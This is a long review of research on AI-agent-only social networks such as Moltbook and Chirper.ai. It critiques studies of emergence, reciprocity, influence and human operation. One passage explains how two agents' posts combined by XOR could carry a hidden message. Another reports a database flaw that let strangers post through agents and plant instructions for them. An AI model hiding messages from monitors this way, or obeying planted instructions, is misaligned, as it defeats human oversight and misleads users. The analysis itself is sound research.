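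Kopteva (2026), in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, repeatedly sampled up to 750 Moltbook posts at a time during April and May and found that consecutive samples had more similar vocabulary than samples paired in shuffled order. The site's vocabulary therefore changed gradually, which could be because agents kept answering each other or because a topic stayed in the news. Several other apparent patterns failed their checks.

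A shuffle also changes only the recorded data. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) cautions that it does not show what an actual intervention would do. To find out whether a post influenced other agents, researchers would have to hide it from some of them and compare what the two groups wrote.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2026) uses information theory to look for evidence that a group of agents does something its members would not do separately. A link between the agents' actions does not by itself show this.

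Riedl's measures build on mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. One bit is enough to settle the result of a fair coin toss. Measured over time, mutual information shows how well agents' actions in one round predict what happens in a later one. For two agents A and B and an outcome Y, it divides into four parts:

I(A, B; Y) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

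Redundant information is available from either agent, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from both together. Coin tosses give a pure case of each:

| Set-up | From A alone | From B alone | From both | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both report the same toss, which is the outcome | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | Redundant |
| A's toss is the outcome, and B tosses a separate coin | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | Unique to A |
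| A and B toss separate coins, and the outcome is whether they differ | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | Synergistic |

The last row is the logical operation XOR, or "exclusive or". If A's coin shows heads, the coins are still equally likely to match or differ. Someone who sees both coins knows whether they match.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about a relevant outcome. This would make claims of emergence testable, but the data alone don't determine the amount of synergy. For two agents, the data give three quantities (the information from A, from B and from both together), while the equation has four unknowns, so researchers have to define one themselves, usually redundancy. Riedl used a common definition, which sets redundancy equal to the smaller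 of the two agents' individual amounts of information.

That definition can yield positive synergy for agents that don't influence each other. Suppose A and B each independently choose heads or tails at random once and then always repeat that choice, and the outcome is the pair of choices they make next. Each agent's current choice supplies one bit of information about the outcome, and together they supply two. Under the definition, one bit is redundant, which leaves one bit of synergy. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the definition can yield redundancy between unrelated sources. A positive synergy score therefore means little until researchers compare it with a null model that preserves each agent's own habits.

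### Ten agents and a hidden number

In Riedl's game, ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and their guesses must add up to a hidden target. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They cannot see each other's guesses and do not know how many agents are playing. If the target is 55, the group can succeed only if its members guess differently, because the total is 50 when everyone guesses 5 and 60 when everyone guesses 6.

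Riedl ran 600 groups on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with 200 in each of three conditions:

- **Plain:** The prompt asked the agent to help its group reach the number and recommended binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the range that is still possible.
- **Persona:** The prompt also described a character, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who lives in Berlin.
- **Persona and reasoning about others:** The agent also had to consider what others might guess and "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group".

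One of Riedl's two main tests, the practical criterion, uses the score

Ψ = I(group's error now; group's error later) − Σ I(one agent's guess now; group's error later)

where Σ means adding up the results for all ten agents. The score is positive if the group's error predicts its later error better than the agents' guesses do when added up one by one. A negative score settles nothing, because the sum subtracts information that several agents share several times. The other test, emergence capacity, measures how much synergistic information each pair of agents carries about its own next two guesses, and takes the median over all pairs.

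Riedl built a null model by cutting each game into short blocks of rounds and shuffling the blocks. On the practical criterion, groups in all three conditions scored above this baseline. On emergence capacity, the plain and persona groups clearly scored above it, but the result for groups reasoning about others was borderline (p = 0.099). Riedl's online summary describes both scores as significantly elevated for groups reasoning about others, but these tests give the weakest evidence for that condition. When games were tested individually on the practical criterion, about 3.5% of groups had a p-value below 0.05, less than the 5% expected by chance, so the finding depends on pooling hundreds of games.

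The instruction to think about others had a clearer effect on stability, which Riedl measured by how well the guesses of three agents predicted the group's later error. Stability was well above zero with the instruction and close to zero in the other two conditions. However, adding a third agent's guesses to those of the most informative pair improved the prediction by practically nothing. The instruction seems to have aligned agents with each other more than it created three-way synergy. Success rates did not differ significantly between conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better.

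#### A different null, a different answer

Riedl repeated the tests with other estimators, another definition of redundancy and only the early rounds, and generally still found signs of emergence. The results were much less clear when Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two and recalculated emergence capacity after removing either simple time trends or the behaviour of scripted agents that only did binary search. The table gives the p-values.

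| Condition | Time trends removed | Scripted binary search removed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
| Persona | 0.000003 | 0.896 |
| Persona and reasoning about others | 0.991 | 0.025 |

The results reverse in the comparison with scripted agents. Riedl considers this comparison stricter because it removes what agents would do by following the feedback independently, which is a good reason to prefer it. Ten agents with the same search rule and the same feedback will swing up and down together, and this shared cause may explain the synergy in the plain and persona groups. Riedl attributes the 0.991 to sparse data, but the 0.025 comes from the same sparse data and is one of many tests. With all conditions pooled, the practical criterion stayed positive after Riedl removed the scripted behaviour. The evidence for some group-level structure is fairly good, but there is much less evidence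 about which prompt produced the most synergy.

Riedl also ran the game on four other models. Groups using the small model Llama 3.1 8B solved it at most 14% of the time, yet their pooled result for emergence capacity was highly significant. A group can therefore pass a test for emergence even if it is bad at its task.

### Emergent but prompted

Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so the prompts caused the differences between conditions. The instruction to complement the group made the agents' behaviour more stable and, by the strictest test, produced measurable synergy. That synergy is emergent in the statistical sense, but it was also prompted. The prompt did not specify which agents should guess high and which low, so the agents still had to develop their division of roles during the game.

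An operator could even produce purely synergistic information entirely through prompts. The operator could tell one agent to post a random string of zeros and ones, and another to post a secret message combined with that string by XOR. Either post alone would look random, but anyone with both could recover the message.

The naming game is nearly the reverse case. No prompt told the agents which letter to agree on, and the agreement depended on interaction. But once a population has settled on a letter, anyone who knows one agent's choice can predict all the others, so the information is redundant. The finished convention need not show synergy, even though the process of reaching it may have involved some. A synergy test can therefore miss a pattern that arose from interaction, and it cannot show whether an instruction produced the patterns it detects.

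### Runs, data and a suitable null

Agents that have interacted are not independent observations. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, had eight copies of a Qwen3 model discuss a budget for 30 rounds. Half had one private brief and half had another. Each copy answered a short personality questionnaire before and after the discussion. In each of two scenarios, the answers shifted about 0.18 points more per trait than those of copies that had the same briefs but never talked.

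Because the eight copies in a run had influenced each other, Zheng and colleagues counted each run as one observation. They compared eight runs with discussion to five without. There are 1,287 ways to divide 13 runs into groups of those sizes, and in one scenario the real division gave the largest difference, so p was 0.0008. A smaller side experiment had only three runs of each kind. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value was 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05 however large the effect.

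Zheng and colleagues also had agents write alone, with the same number of model calls. This produced about three quarters of the shift seen with discussion, and the remaining difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14 in one scenario and 0.39 in the other). Comparing discussion with idle agents instead would have made conversation appear responsible for an effect that came largely from generating text.

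Moltbook is a single run, so researchers can use its millions of posts to describe precisely what happened there, but not to estimate how often repeated runs would develop the same way.

Information measures also need many time steps. Small samples make mutual information look larger than it is, which inflates synergy. If each guess is recorded only as high or low, the current and next guesses of two agents can combine in 16 ways, or 81 ways with three levels. About 23% of Riedl's games ended before round ten. The full decomposition becomes impractical with six or more agents, so researchers usually measure pairs or trios and may miss synergy that appears only in larger groups. Riedl and Rosas recommend first checking that the software gives the right answer for known cases such as XOR.

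Collecting more data cannot correct a null model that omits a shared cause. Riedl could simulate binary search because the prompt recommended it. On Moltbook, researchers can account for the platform's public instructions and outages, but they would also need to account for persona files and private messages they have not seen.

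## What agents do on agent-only social networks

An agent-only network is a social platform where only AI agents are meant to post. Researchers have collected millions of posts from two of these networks, Chirper.ai and Moltbook, and compared them with what people do on Mastodon, Twitter and Reddit. Most of this work describes what the accounts did without establishing who or what directed them. A few studies also test whether contact with other agents changed an agent's behaviour.

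### A year on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai resembles X. A person writes a short description of an agent's character, the agent completes its own backstory, and the platform runs it without further input from its creator. At each step the platform prompts the agent to choose an action, such as posting, replying, searching for a word or following another agent. The agents run on a pool of models, according to *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026).

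*Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network* (Zhu, He et al., 2025) compared 65,856 of these agents with users of Mastodon's largest server. Agents mentioned other accounts in 31% of their posts and comments, against 3% on Mastodon. Of the 232,858 mentions that pointed outside the collected data, 99.83% were of accounts that did not exist. On average, 42% of an agent's posts disclosed personal details such as a job or location, compared with 23% for people. Zhu and colleagues linked these disclosures to the descriptions that the agents' creators had written.

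Descriptions may also account for much of the abuse on the site. Agents that people had designed to be abusive wrote most of the abusive posts, while agents whose descriptions showed no abusive intent wrote just over a fifth. Comments under abusive posts were abusive about eight times as often as comments elsewhere, because agents parroted the post. These agents were reacting to another agent, but a model might react the same way if a researcher showed it the post and asked for a reply.

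In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) followed 32,000 Chirper agents for a year. They looked for homophily, the tendency to connect with others like oneself, by measuring how close in meaning two agents' posts were. Agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow a similar agent, and the similarity existed before they connected. Backstories could produce this, since an agent with a backstory about cats will probably search for cats and find other agents with similar backstories.

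There is also evidence that connected agents influence each other. Over time, agents' posts became less like their backstories and more like the posts of agents they were connected to. Similarity between connected agents grew sixfold in a year, even among the 4,805 agents that had no backstory. Initial similarity can't explain that growth, but a general shift could, for instance if the platform changed its models and all agents began to write more alike. Hashemi and Macy also found that detection software became better at recognising the agents' posts as AI-written, which fits such a shift, though they attribute it to agents reinforcing each other's style. Comparing connected agents with pairs that never connected would help distinguish influence from a general shift.

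Their prediction test gives a rough idea of how much an agent's neighbours matter beyond its instructions. Given only an agent's backstory, software predicted whether the agent was for or against humans with an F1 score of 80.1 (100 is perfect). Adding the neighbours' posts and opinions raised the score to 83.3. For political leaning, it rose from 64.2 to 69.2. These small gains may not come from the neighbours' influence, since connected agents were similar to begin with.

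Two measures of polarisation gave conflicting results. Liberal and conservative agents were less separated than people on one scale (0.13 against 0.58, where 1 means complete separation) but scored higher than people on another (0.78 against 0.33–0.42). Hashemi and Macy had first removed agents without a clear leaning, which may have raised the second score. Agents' attitudes to humans also formed two peaks, one wholly hostile and one wholly friendly. Each agent's score was the average of its posts on the subject, so an agent with a single non-neutral post automatically landed on one of the peaks.

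About 31% of agents posted something toxic at least once, and toxic agents clustered together less than toxic users do in human networks.

### Eight months of Moltbook

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) has the longest record of Moltbook. It covers the site from its launch to 6 October, with 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 agents. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then fell by more than 90%. In October the site still received about 10,000 posts a day.

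Attention was very unequal, as it is on Reddit. Most posts got few comments and a small number got thousands, so the distribution had a heavy tail. During the launch, the tail followed a power law, as in a scale-free network. Over the whole eight months, a lognormal curve, which eventually drops faster than a power law, fit better.

De Marzo and colleagues also measured how quickly posts lose attention. For every half-hour they calculated the average proportional growth in a post's comments:

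γ(t) = average of [N(t) / N(t − 30 minutes)] − 1

where N(t) is the number of comments a post has received by age t. This growth falls roughly in proportion to t<sup>−1.23</sup>, so at ten hours it is about 6% of what it was at one hour. Earlier research on Twitter found a decline close to 1/t, which would give 10%. Few discussions on Moltbook develop into long exchanges. As a thread grows it gets wider but hardly deeper, and in threads with at least 25 comments the longest chain of replies typically has three levels.

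Agents differ most clearly from people in how upvotes increase with comments. On Reddit, posts with ten times as many comments have about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook, they have only about six times as many, as the number of upvotes grows with the number of comments to the power 0.79. De Marzo and colleagues checked whether downvotes, the author's standing, argumentative threads or votes that stop arriving before comments do could explain this, and none did. Downvotes, for example, made up only 0.31% of votes.

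They call the pattern a stable signature of AI agents, but it may have a more mundane explanation. An agent can comment on a post many times but is supposed to upvote it only once. If agents comment repeatedly in long threads, comments will outnumber upvotes even when every participant approves of the post. People also comment repeatedly on Reddit, so this would explain the difference from Reddit only if agents do it more. Counting distinct commenters instead of comments would show whether it does.

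### Whether contact changes an agent

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tests whether taking part in Moltbook changed its agents. (Neither Li wrote *The Moltbook Illusion*, which is by a different Li.) The paper defines socialisation as a change in an agent's observable behaviour caused by sustained interaction, beyond any change that would have happened anyway. The data run to 8 February, and the table lists the measures.

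| Question | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the vocabulary settle? | Words and phrases that appear or disappear each day | Turnover continues after the launch |
| Does the content converge? | Similarity between days' average posts, and between individual posts | Averages become nearly identical, but individual posts stay dissimilar |
| Do topics tighten? | Similarity of each post to its ten nearest neighbours that day | Rises for about three days, then stays level |
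| Do agents change? | Distance between the earlier and later halves of an agent's posts | Modest, and smallest for the most active agents |
| Do they change together? | Direction of each agent's change | No common direction, and no movement towards the site's average |
| Do votes affect content? | Whether later posts resemble an agent's well-rated posts more than its badly rated ones | No more than after shuffling the votes |
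| Do agents absorb what they comment on? | Similarity to a post before and after commenting on it | About the same change as for a random post |
| Do leaders last? | Daily ranking by attention from agents that themselves get attention | Fewer than ten stand out on any day, and they keep changing |
| Is there a shared memory? | 45 posts asking agents to recommend notable users or posts | 15 drew comments, and one drew valid recommendations |

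The two tests of influence have the best controls. For votes, the researchers took ten consecutive posts by an agent, found the top and bottom 30% by score, and checked whether the agent's next ten posts moved towards the top group and away from the bottom one. Repeating the calculation with the scores shuffled among the ten posts gave almost the same results. For comments, they compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting with the 20 it wrote afterwards, and used random posts from the same day as a baseline. Again there was no visible difference.

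Li and colleagues call this inertia and suggest that an agent's course comes from its model or initial prompt. This is expected from OpenClaw's design, because the persona file is in the context at every visit, while the previous day's posts may not be. But the tests can't separate the model's contribution from the prompt's, because the researchers varied neither.

Their measure was also fairly coarse. It would hardly register an agent that picked up a phrase or a useful technique from another agent but kept writing about the same subjects. And the average may not represent ordinary agents well, because nine accounts wrote about 40% of the comments in the data. If those accounts also had enough posts to qualify, they would dominate the comment test.

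Some of the other results are weaker than they look. An average over thousands of posts is steady from day to day whether or not agents influence each other, and the most active agents may seem to change least because their averages cover more posts. In the test of shared memory, 30 of the 45 questions got no comments, whereas 81% of posts in the data got at least one, so many agents may never have seen the questions.

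### Upvotes and templates

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, reach a different conclusion about votes. They combined ten public data sets covering 148,335 agents in Moltbook's first month and report that agents post more after a success and drift from their stated personas.

Feng and colleagues found each agent's most upvoted post and calculated what share of the agent's posts came after it. The share was about 60% among agents with the most karma (Moltbook's running total of approval) and about 35% among agents with little. They treat anything above 50% as a sign that the reward increased posting. But the share depends on when the most upvoted post happened to come. An agent that posts once a day for ten days, and has its greatest success on day four, scores 60% without changing its pace. To show that reward increased posting, the study would need to compare posting rates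 before and after the successful post, or shuffle the votes as Li and colleagues did.

The drift result has a similar problem. After their most upvoted post, 71% of agents wrote posts that were less similar to their own description, with average similarity falling from 0.345 to 0.256. Both figures are below the 0.49 the same study reports for randomly matched agents and posts, so they are hard to interpret. Similarity was also generally falling over time, perhaps because agents begin by introducing themselves. On 9 February, 96% of posts were code for minting a cryptocurrency, which does not resemble any agent's description. Li and colleagues' shuffled test is better evidence on whether votes change content, and it showed no effect.

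Feng and colleagues also looked for shared conventions. They grouped the posts in 189 submolts by meaning and gave a language model the ten most central posts in each group. The model identified a clear norm in 406 of 861 groups, and 130 submolts had at least one such group. The ten posts nearest the centre of a group will always look alike, so the count of norms is probably too high. Many templates also existed beforehand. Minting posts, which must follow a fixed format to work, made up 57.2% of all posts in the data.

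There is better evidence that agents objected to this flood. In submolts with no connection to cryptocurrency, 305 of 886 posts discussing the minting complained about it, sometimes in communities it had never reached. One protested that there were "zero actual conversations". These posts respond to what other accounts did, so an agent with an empty feed could not have written them in the same way. It is unclear whether the dislike of spam came from training, a persona file or an annoyed operator.

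Comments were also hostile more often under posts that attacked another agent (13.7%) than under other posts (3.6%). Feng and colleagues call this contagion, but some agents may have been reacting to a contentious subject rather than to each other.

### A society or a hollow one

*Agents in the Wild* contains both of the main interpretations of Moltbook. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied 27,269 agents there over nine days. They write that the agents "spontaneously develop governance, economies, tribal identities, and organized religion" within three to five days, but later call the interaction between agents structurally hollow.

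The evidence that agents formed a society is mostly keyword counts. Words about governance appeared 99,952 times and words about economics 99,379 times. These counts show that agents wrote about rules and trade, but not that any agent followed a rule or completed a sale. Crustafarianism, the lobster religion, had 51 subscribers, fewer than one agent in 500. One agent automatically reserved about 30% of the submolts, and only a tenth of those received a post.

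Zhang and colleagues also describe three stages of development. Identity was the main topic for the first two days, discussion of institutions then increased, and by the fifth day governance and economics were the main topics. But the site grew from 149 agents to more than 27,000 during this period, and the later posts came largely from different accounts, so the sequence does not show that any group of agents matured.

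For the hollow view they have measurements of the exchanges themselves:

- 88.8% of comments replied directly to a post, not to another comment.
- 51.2% of comments were exact duplicates, including one text that appeared 10,637 times.
- 55.1% of posts received no comments.
- 47.3% of submolts went silent within an hour of their creation.

This is much stronger evidence, although it describes a chaotic launch. Of the larger discussions De Marzo and colleagues examined over eight months, only 13.2% consisted entirely of direct replies to the post. Moltbook's threads are shallow, but not as uniformly flat as the early data suggest.

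Zhang and colleagues also overstate their findings in this half of the paper. They write in the abstract that agents who discuss consciousness most interact least, but in their own breakdown, the quarter of agents with the most identity language averaged 22.1 partners, compared with 18.0 for the quarter with the least. The agents in between averaged more than either group. They also report that posts containing attacks or manipulation scored six times as high as others, but four posts with between 586,000 and 731,000 points each account for more than half of the attack posts' total. Those scores are far higher than the number of active agents, and another post at the time included working code for casting many votes at once.

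The two interpretations are compatible as long as the first only describes what agents wrote about. Agents wrote a great deal about institutions but seldom answered one another. An institution that affects its members requires more than posts about institutions, and there is little evidence that the agents formed one.

### Four figures for reciprocity

Reciprocity measures how often, when one agent has commented on something by another, the second has also commented on something by the first. Low reciprocity on Moltbook is a large part of the case that interaction there is hollow, but the reported figures differ by a factor of 18. The highest comes from Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, and the lowest from *The Moltbook Illusion*.

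| Study | Period | Comments | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 3.5 days | 115,031 | 19.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 9 days | 345,580 | 4.1% |
| Feng and colleagues | 1 month | 3,156,286 | 2.9% |
| Li | 14 days | 447,043 | 1.09% |

Different definitions could explain part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues count 3,083 pairs of agents that commented on each other and 142,899 pairs in which only one did, so 2.1% of pairs are mutual. Each mutual pair contains two links, so the share of links that were returned is about twice as high, at 4.1%. Holtz also counts links. A study that found 1.09% of pairs to be mutual would have found that about 2.2% of links were returned.

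Missing data have a larger effect, lowering measured reciprocity because a returned link counts only if the data contain both directions. If 20% of links are returned but a data set records a random quarter of all links, only 5% of the recorded links will appear to be returned. Holtz's figures imply about 6,900 mutual pairs by 31 January. Zhang and colleagues found fewer than half as many, although their period includes nearly all of Holtz's and runs five days longer. Mutual pairs stay mutual, so Zhang and colleagues must either be missing many comments or have counted links differently. Li and colleagues' daily totals, which add up to about 1.25 million comments by the same date, suggest that comments are missing.

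Bulk commenting lowers reciprocity further. Suppose ordinary agents form 1,000 links and 200 are returned. If one account then comments on posts by 4,000 other agents and none reply, reciprocity drops from 20% to 4%, even though the ordinary agents behave as before. This is a realistic concern because Li attributes 32% of comments in that study's data to four accounts.

Reciprocity on Moltbook is also hard to compare with reciprocity among people. Li reports that it is 23 times lower than in human networks, and Holtz cites human rates of 30–70%. On Chirper.ai, Hashemi and Macy found that 42.8% of follow links were returned, about the same as on Twitter. But following an account back takes one action and lasts, whereas an agent can return a comment only if it comes across a suitable post. A fairer benchmark would be how often Reddit users comment on each other over the same number of days.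 Reciprocity on Moltbook was probably low, but none of the four figures is a good estimate of reciprocity among ordinary agents.

### What human-like curves can show

De Marzo and colleagues argue that Moltbook's curves emerge because its agents follow majorities and prefer popular content, as agents do in laboratory experiments. However, many processes produce such curves, including some that involve no preference for popular content.

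A list of recent edits can be enough to draw many agents to a few pages. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied agents that left notes for one another on a public wiki, which had such a list but no index. They simulated newcomers who opened a new page 26% of the time and otherwise chose the page on a random line of the last 100 edits. A page with many recent edits filled more lines, so newcomers chose it more often, and their edits moved it back to the top. The model didn't use a page's subject, quality or total popularity. In the simulation, 2.8% of pages attracted at least 20 agents, compared with 3.1% on the real wiki.

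Moltbook's feed can also rank posts by score, which gives popular posts more exposure and therefore more votes. In Larooij and Törnberg's simulated network, removing a rule that favoured popular posts sharply reduced inequality, but nobody has run that experiment on Moltbook.

The feed may also explain why attention fades. At 10,000 posts a day, a new post drops out of the 25 most recent in less than four minutes. After that, agents with a checklist like the one Wilson and colleagues used, which tells them to read the 25 newest posts, will see it only if they find it another way. Interest in old posts would appear to collapse even if agents found them just as good as new ones. People on Reddit and Twitter also depend on feeds, so the attention curves may be similar only because the platforms are.

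Duplicates and bulk posting alone can create a heavy tail. De Marzo and colleagues removed 33,578 posts that bots had flooded with comments. These were 0.8% of posts but held about half of all stored comments, often in suspiciously nearly round numbers such as 1,005 or 2,005. They measured the tail after removing these posts, so the worst flooding does not explain it. However, their filter keeps a thread if at least half its comments are unique and at least a fifth come from different accounts, so much repetition could remain.

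Any two agents in the early reply network were on average 2.91 steps apart. Holtz also notes that a few accounts commenting on everyone would produce paths this short, even if no agents held a conversation.

### If people directed many of the accounts

Li found signs of human direction in more than half of the agents that could be classified. If people were behind much of the activity, the findings above would need to be reinterpreted. Counts of what the accounts did would still be correct, including that threads were shallow, half the early comments were copies, and attention faded within hours. But they would describe a website and its users rather than how language models behave with one another.

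The upvote pattern is more open to doubt, because it is characteristic of AI agents only if the agents themselves decided how to vote. The increase in posting that Feng and colleagues report is also more open to doubt, because an operator whose agent has just had a popular post has an obvious reason to ask for another.

Scripted accounts could also affect the finding of inertia. They will not change, no matter what they comment on, and enough of them would hide a response in the other accounts. If only one agent in five reads and adapts, the average change across all agents is a fifth of the change in those that adapt, and could easily disappear in the noise. Li and colleagues' result is good evidence against a strong influence across the whole site, but it doesn't show how an agent responds when no person or script is choosing its posts.

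De Marzo and colleagues consider direct human control of individual interactions unlikely because there were so many of them. This is a fair argument that people didn't type the 19 million comments themselves, but it doesn't count against the possibility that a person wrote one instruction and let an agent, or a few hundred agents, carry it out.

The Chirper.ai results are more convincing because creators there write a description of an agent but have no direct control over what it posts, so human intervention after that is unlikely to explain why connected agents are similar. The descriptions still shaped the agents from the start, except for the 4,805 agents that had none. The growing similarity in that group is therefore the most promising sign of influence between agents in any of these data sets.

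## Tracing the human operators on Moltbook

Moltbook's operators can ask their agents to post at any moment, which creators on Chirper.ai cannot do. In Moltbook's first days, strangers could also post through other people's agents.

### The exposed database

On 31 January, three days after the launch, 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reported that a badly configured database let anyone post anything through the site's agents. According to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*, the security researcher Jameson O'Reilly found the fault and 404 Media confirmed it independently.

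The security company Wiz found the same fault separately, and its *Hacking Moltbook* explains how it worked. Moltbook kept its data with a hosting service called Supabase, and the code that every visitor's browser downloaded included a Supabase key. This is normal if the database has rules about which records each visitor may read or change, but Moltbook's database had none. Within minutes, Wiz's researchers could read the whole database, including 35,000 email addresses, 4,060 private conversations between agents, and every agent's own access key. Anyone with an agent's key could post and send messages under its name. The researchers could also rewrite existing posts, and they changed one to prove it. They contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook closed the last gap at about 01:00 the next morning.

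Wiz showed that impersonation was possible but had no evidence of how often it happened. People could also pose as agents without the fault, because the site accepted posts sent by a simple web request and didn't check that a model had written them. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune there was no way to verify whether a post came from an agent or a person posing as one. *When Agents Talk* describes people who got around the site's verification to run large spam campaigns and plant instructions for agents to follow.

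The database also listed about 1.5 million agents but only 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". But anyone could register accounts in an automated loop, and Li found that only 55,932 agents, less than 4% of the 1.5 million, had posted by 10 February. Li's ownership records list 18,651 X accounts, or about one for every three agents that posted.

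Even that average is rough, because many agents had no known owner. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) studied conversations from Moltbook's first week and found that agents unclaimed by any human wrote about 90% of the comments.

Zerhoudi and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Wiz. They found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, only eight of which had more than one agent, and wrote that there were no bot farms. This doesn't follow, since one person can open many X accounts. About 71% of the linked accounts had a default picture and no biography, and the typical one had no followers. Li found 1,448 groups of agents with matching base names, which suggests that some people ran many agents. One group had 167 agents called "coalition_node" with different endings. The groups contained 31% of the agents in Li's early data, but unconnected people could have chosen some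 of the more common names, such as "Gpt".

Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, found that several viral screenshots of Moltbook posts could be traced to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. Moltbook's staff also deleted some real posts, including the one that Wiz had edited, so a missing post is not necessarily fake. Still, screenshots are poor evidence of what agents usually wrote, because people chose which ones to share and had reasons to choose the strangest.

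### Timing as a fingerprint

The Network Contagion Research Institute analysed about 47,000 posts from the first three days and called attribution on Moltbook "fundamentally ambiguous". Li tried to resolve the ambiguity using the heartbeat, reasoning that an agent woken by a timer should post at regular intervals, whereas people prompt agents at irregular times.

Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between an account's posts:

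CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / mean gap

Suppose two accounts each post six times in 20 hours, so both have an average gap of four hours.

| Account | Gaps between posts, in hours | Standard deviation | CoV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 3.8, 4.1, 4.0, 4.2, 3.9 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Irregular | 0.5, 2, 16, 0.5, 1 | 6.0 | 1.5 |

Li treated a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous posting and a CoV above 1 as a sign of human prompting, and classed accounts in between as mixed. Li classified only accounts with at least five posts, which were 9,838 of the 55,932 that had posted. Of these, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as mixed. The human-influenced accounts are therefore a majority of the accounts Li classified but less than 10% of all accounts that posted.

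The paper also gives a quite different split for 7,807 accounts with at least three posts, classing 26.5% as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced. The lower minimum probably explains part of the difference. An account with three posts has only two gaps between posts, and the CoV of two gaps cannot exceed about 1.4 (or 1, under one common version of the formula), however irregularly it posts. Accounts with short histories therefore tend to look more regular than they are.

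### Agents that the method would misclassify

An agent can wake regularly and still post irregularly, because it may decide that it has nothing to say. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time. The number of cycles from one post to the next then has a mean of 1/*p* and a standard deviation of √(1 − *p*)/*p*. Dividing the second by the first gives

CoV = √(1 − p)

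The length of the cycle cancels out, so the result is the same for any heartbeat.

| Chance of posting at each visit | CoV | Li's category |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | Autonomous |
| 90% | 0.32 | Autonomous |
| 75% | 0.50 | Borderline |
| 50% | 0.71 | Mixed |
| 10% | 0.95 | Mixed |

An agent therefore counts as autonomous only if it posts on more than three quarters of its visits. Agents with a checklist like Wilson and colleagues', which told them to post "if inspired", could easily fall short of that. An agent that decides whether to post is more likely to be classed as mixed than a script that posts every time.

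The posting rates Li reports are also too high for accounts posting once per four-hour heartbeat. The typical autonomous account posted 11.3 times a day, but a four-hour cycle allows only six visits. These accounts must have posted more than once per visit or used a faster timer, and some may have been simple scripts.

Selective posting alone cannot push the CoV above 1, but an interruption can. Li reports that a 44-hour outage followed the security breach. If an agent has twenty gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44, its mean gap is 5.9 hours, the standard deviation is 8.5 hours, and the CoV is about 1.4. The method would classify this agent as human-influenced even though nobody had touched it. More generally, with *n* gaps of four hours and one of 44,

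CoV² = (n + 1)(n + 121) / (n + 11)² − 1

which stays above 1 until *n* reaches 77. That many gaps would take nearly 13 days in addition to the outage, and Li's data cover only 14 days in total. So any agent that posted exactly every four hours on both sides of the outage, and had enough posts to qualify, would count as human-influenced unless Li removed the long gap. Li's description of the method mentions removing only gaps shorter than one second.

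Moltbook switched from visits every four hours to every half hour on 5 February, in the middle of Li's data, which could have had a similar effect. An agent with twenty four-hour gaps before the change and a hundred half-hour gaps after it has a CoV of 1.2, even without an outage.

Li's own results suggest that interruptions and schedule changes may be making steady agents look erratic. When Li measured timing over a few days at a time, 47.9% of accounts were regular just after the restart and 39.3% in the last few days, compared with 15.3% over the whole period. Part of the difference, though, may come from new accounts or from the smaller number of gaps in a short window.

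Later studies also cast doubt on the link between irregular timing and human control. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents that were still running in March and found that 99 had irregular timing. They took this as evidence of automation, because the agents acted in rapid bursts separated by pauses. The busiest had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions. These figures show that software can have very irregular timing, but they don't directly contradict Li's classification, because they combine posts and comments, whereas Li used only posts.

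Lewis (2026) criticises Li's method in *Autoreflection*, a philosophical study of how agents describe themselves. Lewis accepts that near-perfect regularity is good evidence of a timer but lists several innocent causes of irregularity. An agent may wake early because another agent mentioned it, retry after reaching a rate limit, or stop because its owner closed a laptop or ran out of paid usage.

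Eziz looked for the heartbeat across the whole site by checking whether comments bunched at the same point in each four-hour cycle. On a scale where 0 means no bunching and 1 means every comment falls at the same point, the result was 0.03. This is weak evidence against Li, because thousands of agents that each kept a strict schedule but started at different times would produce the same result.

### The outage as a natural experiment

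Li had no accounts whose control was known, so Li relied mainly on the outage to validate the method. Moltbook had reset every agent's access key, so operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li expected people who were actively prompting their agents to notice first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

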